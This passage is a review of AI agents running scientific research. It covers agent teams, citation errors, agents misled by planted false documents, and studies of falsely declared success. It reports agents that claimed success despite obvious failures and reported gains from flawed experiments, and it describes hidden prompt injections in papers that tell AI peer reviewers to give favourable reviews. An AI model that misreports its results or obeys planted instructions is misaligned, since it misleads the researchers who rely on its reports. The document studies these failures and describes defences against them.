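The agents then had to find out whether the law held for real spins. Their first experiment would have measured some sequences and used them to predict four others. But ordinary interpolation, which fills gaps between measured points, could have predicted the same four results. The investigator rejected this design because a correct prediction would not have shown that the new law was needed. The revised design compared the four withheld signals, $T_1$ to $T_4$, through one quantity:

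$$S = \frac{-T_1 + T_2 + T_3 - T_4}{4}$$

Two interpolation methods predicted that $S$ would be zero, while the law predicted a positive value. Before the experiment, the investigator fixed ten accuracy criteria, including that $S$ had to be within 20% of the law's prediction. It also specified controls to check the measurement, and any run that failed a control would count as inconclusive even if the predictions were accurate.

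The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed controls that shifted the phase of every pulse by the same amount, which should have left the signal unchanged. The experimentalist found that the signal had drifted upwards by 7.6% over the morning and then jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Because the run alternated every ten minutes between two programs with different phase shifts, a change over time looked like an effect of phase.

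The manager and investigator had made this problem more likely by replacing the original plan, which used a random order in 66-second cycles, with the ten-minute schedule. After the controls failed, the investigator recorded the run as inconclusive and kept the acceptance criteria unchanged. The experimentalist first tried switching programs every 30 seconds, but the controls still failed. Changing the phase within a single program solved the problem.

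The final run collected six hours of measurements in a randomised order, met every criterion and passed every control. The measured value of $S$ was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, compared with the law's prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

The investigator's verdict on the first run followed a preset rule, so it required less judgement than it might seem. Still, the investigator had set the rule itself and applied it even though the result was favourable. There is less concern that it repeated the experiment to get the answer it wanted, because the first run already agreed with the theory. The larger concern is that the raw data stayed on the instrument's computer, so the investigator had to rely on the experimentalist's reports, and an inaccurate one could have misled it. A single investigation also can't show how often these agents would catch a faulty run.

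Other laboratories keep people closer to the process. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), a person sets the objective and the agent has no direct access to the hardware. During one 18.9-hour experiment, the agent added, without further human input, a measurement to check a weak feature in its data. *An AI scientist for autonomous quantum microscopy of magnetic minerals* (2026) recommends experiments designed to catch failures that routine checks miss, and says researchers should verify key conclusions.

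### AutoScientists works without a lead agent

Longer investigations may go through the loop dozens of times, and someone has to decide which directions to continue. In the diamond laboratory, the investigator agent made most of these decisions. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) uses a team of agents without a central planner. Its experiments run entirely on computers, and in each one an agent changes a program, runs it and measures its performance.

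Usually, three analyst agents propose experiments and six other agents run them. All nine share a record of every experiment, including failures, and a copy of the best program so far. They start by suggesting directions and criticising one another's ideas on a shared forum, then form teams, each with its own direction. If a team goes, for example, ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or replace teams. A list of failed ideas helps them avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

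Gao, Fang and Zitnik compared this system with Autoresearch, in which a single agent repeatedly changes a program and keeps the changes that help. Both systems used the same coding agent and language model. One task was to improve the training of a small language model, with five minutes of computing for each experiment. The score, in bits per byte, measures how poorly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

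| Test | AutoScientists | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments needed to lower the score from 0.998 to about 0.978 | 34 | 65 |
| Improvements found when starting from 0.9777 | 7 in 93 experiments | 0 in 100 experiments |
| Best score in that second test | 0.9730 | 0.9783 |
| Average leaderboard percentile on 24 biomedical tasks | 74.4 | 66.1 |

In the second test, Autoresearch kept adjusting settings already close to their best values. It never tried the first improvement that AutoScientists found, which changed the order of two operations in the model. But one of AutoScientists' seven improvements recalibrated the starting program to account for noise, so the count of useful changes is slightly too high. On the biomedical tasks, most of the gain came from drug discovery. The standard errors of the two averages were 6 and 7 percentile points, so the size of the overall advantage is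 uncertain.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik matched the computing used for experiments but not the number of tokens. AutoScientists used more tokens, although within the same order of magnitude. By the standard of the budget-matched comparisons described earlier, the result therefore shows better use of experiments, but not of tokens. This advantage could still be valuable in a biology laboratory, where an experiment may cost much more than the agents' reasoning.

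The comparison also doesn't show that a team without a lead agent is better than one with a lead, because Autoresearch uses only one agent. The closest test used AutoScientists teams that were fixed in advance and could not reorganise. They lowered the score on the language-model task from 0.998 to 0.9833, about 72% of the improvement made by the full system, which reached 0.9777. When the agents formed their own initial teams but could not change them later, they reached 0.9806. Reorganising seems to help but accounts for only part of the progress.

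The value of each part of the system depended on the task. When agents could no longer comment on one another's proposals and results, performance fell most on a task about how drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma, where the correlation between predicted and measured values dropped from 0.873 to 0.714. On a task about communication between cells, performance fell most when agents worked entirely alone.

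### Nearly two thousand agents on one set of results

Analysing a large set of experiments can be easier to divide among agents than deciding which experiments to run next. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Shi, Korshunova and colleagues, 2026) presents an atlas of how disrupting individual genes affects cells in mouse brains, covering 1,947 gene disruptions and more than 7.7 million cells.

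OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used 1,946 agents to connect these results with published research. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 032*, each agent analysed one part of the atlas, and together they finished in 32 minutes. One lead linked disruption of the gene Dctn1 to greater activity in genes that help make cholesterol. The researchers suggested a possible connection with neurodegeneration, which still needs to be tested in the laboratory.

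EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes a blinded comparison with a single agent. Experts read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. In 60 judgements, they preferred the team's interpretation 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with 5 ties. Blinding reduces bias towards a particular system, but the experts only stated preferences and did not check whether the biological explanations were true.

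The team also read far more than the single agent, citing more than 700 sources in the largest workload while the single agent cited 11. The comparison therefore shows that experts usually prefer interpretations from a much more extensive analysis, but it can't show that dividing the work was better than giving a single agent more time and tokens. The claim that a person would need months to a year is also a projection, because the researchers estimated how long it would take to review each gene disruption and paper but did not time anyone doing it.

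Parallel analysis can also produce many false leads. If agents tested 1,947 gene disruptions at the usual 5% significance threshold, and none of them affected the measurement, an average of about 97 tests would still appear to show an effect. Researchers can correct for this if they know how many tests the agents ran, including those that found nothing.

Repeating an analysis can catch other mistakes. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), agents worked with a computational biologist on gene disruption data from human immune cells. Separate audit agents repeated an analysis and accounted for differences in gene annotation, which the first run had missed. These differences are a possible confounder, meaning that they could explain an apparent relationship. For example, a gene may appear to have unusually many functions only because researchers have studied it more.

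Judging evidence is a different skill from running an analysis correctly. *NIBench* (2026), which tests agents on brain-imaging research, found that success at following a supplied protocol only partly shows how useful an agent is, because the agent also has to design its own analysis and judge what conclusions the results support.

### How automated experiments go wrong

Automated research often fails before it produces a sound result. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used six agents in four attempts to produce machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating their ideas. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. Four attempts are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the problems recurred.

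The agents tended to fall back on methods familiar from their training data and moved away from the planned method when it became difficult. They lost track of earlier information during long tasks and sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra also found gaps in the agents' knowledge of the field and weaknesses in their experimental designs. Preset criteria, like those in the diamond laboratory, can make it harder to declare a failed experiment successful, but they don't help if the experiment tests the wrong thing.

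Even a completed paper may rest on a flawed experiment. Mansouri and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, had reported improvements based on flawed experiments. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four ways that AI scientists can produce misleading results. Imagine a system that is developing a program to predict which drugs bind to a protein:

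| Problem | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | The system tests the program only on drugs that are easy to classify |
| Data leakage | Information from the test drugs gets into the training data |
| Metric misuse | The system reports a high accuracy, although almost none of the drugs bind and a program could score well by always answering "no" |
| Post-hoc selection bias | The system tries many versions and reports the one that happened to score best on the test |

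Post-hoc selection can produce an apparent success even when every version is useless. If each version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The final paper might describe only the successful version, but a reader would also need to know about the other 19 to judge the result.

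AutoScientists faced a similar risk because its agents used the same validation data throughout the language-model search. When an apparent improvement was small enough to be noise, they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Gao, Fang and Zitnik provide stronger evidence in a separate study of proteins. The agents developed a prediction method on one data set, and the researchers then applied it unchanged to all 217 data sets in the benchmark. Its average correlation with measured results was 0.700, compared with 0.657 for the previous method. The new method was better at ranking protein variants, which the agents had optimised it to do, but its average squared error was slightly higher, at 0.611 compared with 0.605.

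Several of Robin's developers also worked on a newer AI scientist, which *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents as a system for autonomous discovery.

### Why laboratory experiments slow the loop

In mathematics or programming, software can often check an idea as soon as an agent produces it, so a system can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) argues that biomedical research is harder to automate because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AutoScientists' 93 language-model experiments took less than eight hours of training time in total. By contrast, Robin had to wait for people to treat cells and measure the results before proposing its next round of drugs.

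Biological results are also harder to interpret. If a drug fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the exposure too short. If the drug appears to work, the result may be due to chance. Suppose 10% of a system's hypotheses are true. An experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. After one positive result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

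$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.64.$$

A second positive result raises this to about 97%, but only if its errors are independent of those in the first experiment. A repeat measurement with the same fault gives much less reassurance. The diamond laboratory's agents therefore had to change how they collected the data instead of running the first experiment again.

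Each repetition also uses resources that could have been used to test another idea. AutoScientists could check a doubtful improvement with another five-minute training run, whereas repeating a cell experiment takes more cells, materials and staff time. An agent therefore has few laboratory results to learn from, and they may arrive days or months after it made the decisions that led to them. Zitnik and colleagues suggest having scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI reviews the hypotheses as results come in and records which hypothesis each result tested.

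## How mistakes and false claims get into a research report

A team of agents can produce a wrong report even if it runs no experiments. Most of the report's claims start on a web page, pass through a subagent's notes and end in a sentence written by the lead agent, and a mistake can enter at each handover. Some mistakes are accidents, while others happen because somebody put false or manipulative text where agents would read it.

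### From web page to final sentence

Suppose a journal article reports a trial of a migraine drug. Among patients who completed twelve weeks of treatment, 40% of those on the drug had their attacks fall by at least half, compared with 30% of those on a placebo. A subagent reads the article and notes that attacks fell by half in 40% of patients. The lead agent then writes "The drug halves attacks in 40% of migraine patients" and cites the article.

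Each version closely resembles the one before, but the claim has changed a great deal. The note left out the restriction to patients who completed the treatment, although some may have quit because the drug did not help them. It also left out the placebo group, so the final sentence credits the drug with improvements that mostly happened without it. Other errors are possible at each step:

| Handover | Possible error | In the migraine example |
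|---|---|---|
| Web to search results | Missed source | The search does not return a second trial, which found no benefit |
| Search results to pages read | Weak source | The subagent reads a clinic's advertisement instead of the trial report |
| Page to note | Misreading | The subagent copies the placebo figure as the drug's |
| Page to note, or note to report | Lost qualification | "Among patients who completed treatment" disappears |
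| Report to reference list | Invented reference | The citation names an article that does not exist |
| Report to reference list | Wrong citation | The citation leads to a real article about another drug |

A reader who opens the citation will notice an invented reference at once, and a wrong one after a little reading. To notice a dropped qualification, the reader has to compare the report's sentence carefully with the source's. Even a reader who checks every citation won't discover a missed trial, because the report doesn't mention it.

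### How small error rates add up

A lead agent that combines several reports also combines their risks. If each of five subagent reports has a 5% chance of containing a material error, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 \approx 0.23.$$

A checker that catches 70% of errors leaves each report with a 1.5% chance of an uncaught one, and the chance of at least one falls to

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.30)^5 \approx 0.07.$$

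With 20 subagents, the same rates give a 64% chance of an error in the reports without the checker and 26% with it, so larger teams need better checking. The error amplification that Kim and colleagues estimated from execution traces concerns extra work rather than this chance.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but agents running on the same model may well make the same ones. In the extreme case, either all five subagents misread the same ambiguous table or none does. The chance of at least one error is then only 5%, but when the error occurs, all five reports agree, so comparing them doesn't expose it. A checker that runs on the same model might also misread the table, in which case it would catch far fewer than 70% of these errors.

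### Studies that the search never finds

It is hard to count the studies a search missed, because somebody has to know what it should have found. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested fifteen AI literature search tools against a list of 48 known replications, studies that repeat an earlier one, in research on charitable giving. The best tool, Google Scholar Labs, found about a third of them, and most found fewer than ten. All fifteen together found half. Longer prompts with explanations and examples did not help.

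The combined result suggests that the tools tend to miss the same studies. If the fifteen tools had each found just five of the 48, and their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 81%. Adding more search agents may therefore help less than a laboratory expects, particularly if they all use the same search engine. Bekkers tested one narrow field, and replications may be unusually hard to find because their authors do not always label them as such. Some tools also returned many irrelevant papers. Up to 70% of the results from LeapSpace, a product of the publisher Elsevier, were false positives.

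Repeating a search can also produce a different set of papers. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared the results of four widely available AI tools with a collection that librarians had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Questions in ordinary language often returned too few papers, with faulty records and little overlap with the librarians' collection. Boolean queries, which combine search terms with words such as AND and OR, produced more complete and checkable records, but the results still changed between runs. The selection of studies in a review can therefore depend partly on when someone ran the search, even if every record is correct. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, reports a similar pattern for the research assistant Elicit. Elicit's results contained fewer irrelevant papers than full searches for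 evidence reviews, but missed more of the relevant ones.

Reports from different deep research products vary even more, because the products also approach a question differently. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 360 reports from nine systems on the same 40 tasks. Asked about Japan's market for elderly consumers, one system estimated total demand up to 2050 and showed how sensitive the estimate was to its assumptions. Another divided the consumers into groups with different needs. Both reports addressed the task, but a company would plan around different facts depending on which one it read. The GPT-6 version of ChatGPT Deep Research scored 93 out of 100 for covering what the tasks asked, but that score does not measure whether its sources support its claims.

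Systems can also find plenty of sources and choose poor ones. Anthropic's testers noticed that its early agents preferred pages written for search engines to academic papers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested three models on questions written by experts in 32 fields. Reddit accounted for 18.2% of the links GPT-5.1 cited, compared with under 1% for the other two models. Reddit posts are poor evidence that a drug works, though they may be good evidence of what patients complain about.

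### Links to pages that do not exist

The main purpose of Rao and colleagues' study was to find out how often cited web addresses lead nowhere. They requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An address with a saved copy had once been real and counted as stale. One without a copy counted as invented:

$$\text{invented links} = \text{failed links} - \text{stale links}$$

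The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as invented may have led to real pages that it never saved. Rao and colleagues still consider their rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as failures.

They applied the method to the answers of ten systems to 100 research questions from DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of deep research:

| System | Links per question | Failed | Probably invented |
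|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 3.0 to 24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

At these rates, an average report from Google's system contained about fifteen invented links, and one from OpenAI's contained one or two. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But almost three-quarters of the deep research links came from Google's system, and OpenAI's rate was below the average for ordinary search. The difference therefore seems to depend more on how a product handles links than on whether it does deep research. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's system may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect it to check.

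In the separate test with expert questions, the failure rate also varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a missing source can matter most.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which performs the same checks, and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure may be slightly too low, because in another count in the paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were still classed as probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links failed. The program couldn't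 classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated visitors.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not a guide to today's products. The 28 November edition of *Weekend reads* (2026) from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". But nine days earlier, the site had reported that a publisher retracted an editorial by an education journal's own editors because of fake references.

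### Tracing errors to individual agents

A citation is faithful if the cited page supports the claim. This is a harder standard to meet than having a working link, which shows only that the page exists. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues measured citation faithfulness and traced each failure to the agent that introduced it.

They studied the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench as of May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, search agents condense web pages, research agents write notes with citations, and a lead agent assembles the report. In MS-Agent, another agent drafts the chapters before the lead agent assembles them.

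Comparing every sentence with hundreds of full web pages would be impractical. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each sentence only with what the agent that wrote it had received. A language model answered four questions in order and stopped at the first "no":

| Question | Error if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the agent's inputs support the whole sentence? | Hallucination |
| Do they still support it without the passages that lack a citation? | Reliance on uncited input |
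| Does the sentence have a citation? | Uncited output |
| Do the passages with the same citations support it on their own? | Insufficient citations |

Under this test, repeating a false claim that arrived with a citation doesn't count as an agent's error. To find where such a claim began, the method starts with the final report and checks whether the last agent handled the sentence correctly. If it did, the method applies the same test to the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues backward until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

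On 20 questions, with about 200 sentences for most agents, the share of sentences with a mistake varied greatly:

| System | Extracts or summaries of one document | Research agent's notes | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% | 70.8% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

Agents were most reliable when they summarised one document at a time. When AI-Q's search agent summarised all the results of a query together, its error rate rose to 62.0%. Many of these mistakes are missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements. In this test, a sentence is a hallucination if any part of it goes beyond its inputs. About 56% of the sentences from AI-Q's research agent were hallucinations, compared with about 10% of those from its lead agent. AI-Q runs its research agent on a small model and its lead agent on a much stronger one, which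 may explain the difference. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and most of its mistakes at every stage were hallucinations.

In the finished reports, citations supported only 58.7% of the claims that needed them for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Readers could not have guessed this from the writing. TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality, although its lead agent repeatedly made up precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. Some of MS-Agent's failures were less serious because the reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original pages.

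The lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the lead agent made relatively few mistakes, but its sentences go straight into the report, whereas many of the subagents' notes are never used. The tracing method also tends to attribute errors to the lead agent. If a research agent invents a claim and the lead agent then drops its citation, the search stops at the lead agent and never reaches the invention. The method did trace some errors further back, including a claim that a search agent invented and the research agent and lead agent both passed on faithfully.

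The automatic verdicts matched the final human label 76% of the time on 50 sentences from AI-Q, so the results are better evidence of large differences between agents than of the exact percentages.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the research agents' notes with short extracts from the pages they cited. The other instructed the lead agent not to use information without a citation. The share of claims with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction, while the overall quality of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so these gains could be partly due to chance. The extracts also raised the share of citations that were relevant to their claims from 87.6% to 94.1%. Giving the lead agent original text makes sense because it removes a handover, but the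 extracts must still fit into its context window.

A report can cite its sources perfectly and still reach unsound conclusions. For example, an agent can cite last year's revenue correctly but make a poor assumption about next year's, and checking the citation won't reveal the problem. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared investment reports by four deep research agents with those of professional analysts, using 25 large American companies. The agents' revenue forecasts were off by 19% to 25% on average, compared with 10.6% for one firm's analysts. The agents came closer to the analysts on some other measures and clearly beat them on free cash flow, the money a company has left after investment. The agents ran on 2025 models, so newer ones may forecast better.

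### When an agent reads a false document

In the examples so far, the web pages were accurate and the agents made the mistakes, but a page can also be false. In July 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues measured how often agents adopt a false conclusion from a document that looks credible (*Is Deep Research Reliable?*).

For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, Zhu and colleagues chose a conclusion they had confirmed to be false, and had a language model write documents supporting it. They added these to the search results of the agents under test without publishing them on the web. The documents contained false content but no hidden instructions. The researchers tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, not if it only mentioned or refuted it.

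No report reached the false conclusion when there were no false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more false documents made little difference (the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five), so the agents apparently didn't need a second source to confirm the first.

Timing mattered much more. The share of reports that adopted the false material's conclusion was 40.5% when the agents received it before starting their research, 44.2% when they received it during the research, and 85.5% when they received it just before writing the report. Late exposure was presumably so harmful because it left the agents little time to find contradicting evidence. A lead agent that receives one last subagent report before writing should therefore check it especially carefully.

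Agents were also influenced by a document's apparent source and style. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions misled them more often than those attributed to obscure ones (61.0% against 46.2%), and documents written like scientific papers misled them more often than social media posts (61.0% against 37.5%). A document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Stronger models were not consistently harder to mislead. The strongest of the three was the most easily misled in WebThinker, while the weakest was the most easily misled in DeerFlow.

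The models could recognise these documents as false when asked to. Before the experiment, five models with web search, including the three that ran the research agents, had each classified every document used in it as misleading. The agents failed to use this ability, probably because their task was to write a report and not to question each source. The screening also limits what the study can show about subtler falsehoods, because Zhu and colleagues discarded any document that even one of the five models failed to recognise as misleading.

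These rates apply only to agents whose search results contained a false document, so they don't measure how often deep research reports are wrong overall. On the open web, an agent would first have to retrieve the false page. Google's Gemini Deep Research was given the false documents as files and also searched the web. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three.

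Zhu and colleagues tested two defences in DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The other was an extra agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and then revised the report. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
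| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify sources | 37% to 57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Both defences helped, but neither was reliable. For the weakest model, using both gave a worse result (62%) than using either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agents, including the false documents, so it could find the false claim again and treat it as confirmed. A laboratory would do better to have its checker look for the original data or search a different collection.

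### Instructions hidden in a document

A prompt injection is text that changes an agent's task, rather than just giving it false evidence as a misleading document does. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to treat the two differently, but they can't guarantee that it always will. A subagent reading a trial report might follow an instruction in the text to rate the trial highly. The lead agent would then receive a favourable rating with no sign of where it came from.

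Some scientists have tried this on peer reviewers who use AI. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a preprint containing an instruction for any AI system to give the paper a good review. The instruction was inside a figure, in lettering too small and too close to the background colour for a reader to notice. It was missing from the version published in the journal.

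In a second case, an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* was published with hidden text asking for a positive review without criticism. The authors confirmed that they had added the text to a revised manuscript (Tomorrow's Publisher, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*, 2026). Nobody who handled the final version removed it. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Canada, drew attention to the text on LinkedIn (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated and retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026).

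These cases show that authors attempt such manipulation, but not how often it works. Journalists had already reported 17 preprints with similar text in 2025, and the researcher Zhicheng Lin pointed out that finding the text in a paper doesn't show whether it changed any review. The text has no effect if the reviewer is a person reading the page or an AI system that ignores it.

An experiment in *JAMA Network Open*, which Tomorrow's Publisher summarises, suggests that hidden instructions can be very effective at swaying AI reviewers. In simulated reviews of medical papers, they raised the quality scores given by three AI systems. Under some conditions, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all. The systems also became worse at finding scientific flaws. Stricter instructions did not consistently prevent these effects. The experiment did not involve human reviewers, who might notice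 that a glowing review did not fit a weak paper.

A journal or laboratory can also search a file for such instructions before an agent reads it. Brown found the preprint by searching for phrases typical of these instructions, then looking for one of their words in the file. This is quick, but it finds only wording that the searcher expects. Comparing the text a program extracts from a file with the text visible on the page could reveal hidden instructions whatever their wording, but it would miss any in plain view. No filter is certain to work, so it also helps to limit the damage, for example by not letting one agent's rating alone decide whether a trial enters a review.

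Rules can also discourage authors from hiding prompts in their papers. South Korean guidelines ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI, according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 26 September. Enforcing a ban requires knowing who inserted the prompt, and authors aren't always responsible. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes organisers who put hidden prompts into submitted papers to catch reviewers using AI. Auer, a reviewer for the AI conference NeurIPS, found hidden prompts in the first paper he was assigned and initially rejected it, blaming the authors. He withdrew his objection after finding prompts in a second paper and reading other researchers' discussion online.

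## How agents check one another's work

A laboratory can ask one agent to check another's report before anybody relies on it. The errors the checking agent can find depend mostly on what it has access to. If it has only the report's text, it can notice that two numbers contradict each other, but it can't tell whether either came from a real experiment. The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest.

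| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | The report contradicts itself | Invented results and undisclosed choices |
| Tracing each claim to its evidence | A source or result does not support the claim | Mistakes in the source, and evidence that nobody looked for |
| Rerunning the code | The reported number does not come out | A flaw that produces the same wrong number every time |
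| Repeating the experiment | The effect does not appear in new data | A fault that both experiments share |
| Machine-checking a proof | A step does not follow from the ones before it | The theorem is not the one that people wanted |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI scientists, ranks checks similarly, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion at the bottom. It places executable tests above physical experiments, perhaps because a test program gives a definite answer. But a program can reproduce a mistake exactly, so new data is usually the better check on a claim about the world.

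### Reading the text

AI reviewers can predict conference decisions about as well as people can. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini that combines five separate reviews of each paper. On past submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it had a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject. Guessing scores 50%, so the human figure mainly shows how inconsistent conference reviewing is.

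Another text-only reviewer did worse. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 200 ICLR submissions. They judged from its reviews that it favoured accepting 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected, a balanced accuracy of 62%. A reviewer could predict decisions fairly well by recognising polished papers, without being able to find their faults.

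Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, tried AI reviewers on papers whose first authors were AI systems. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

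| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score, on the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The reviewers tended to prefer the same papers, but a paper could reach the human stage with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others. The AI scores were compared with human scores only for papers that the AI reviewers had already rated highly, so the differences may not be the same for other papers.

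The AI reviewers were useful for finding contradictions, such as a statistic that one paper gave as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. They were less reliable when a paper simply sounded good. Gemini called one submission "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that it reported only favourable results. The organisers also used a separate program to look up every reference, and only 44% of the submissions had none that it found suspicious. Another program found prompt injections aimed at the reviewers in two papers.

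A paper can pass all these checks and still have little value. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025). She warned that agents' technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement.

### When reviewers share blind spots

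Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. If they share the same blind spots, they all miss the same faults, and the figure stays at 20%. These are correlated errors, and they make agreement between agents weaker evidence than it seems.

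Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Let $c$ be the share of faults that every reviewer misses, and let $q$ be each reviewer's independent chance of missing any other fault. The share that $n$ reviewers all miss is then

$$c + (1-c)\,q^n.$$

Suppose all reviewers miss the same 10% of faults ($c$), and each independently misses 11.1% of the rest ($q$). Each reviewer then misses 20% of faults overall. Three reviewers together miss about 10.1%, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

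*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect with nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The task resembles checking whether a source supports a claim, which research agents often do.

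Kohli calculated how many independent votes the nine models were worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err on the same items. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

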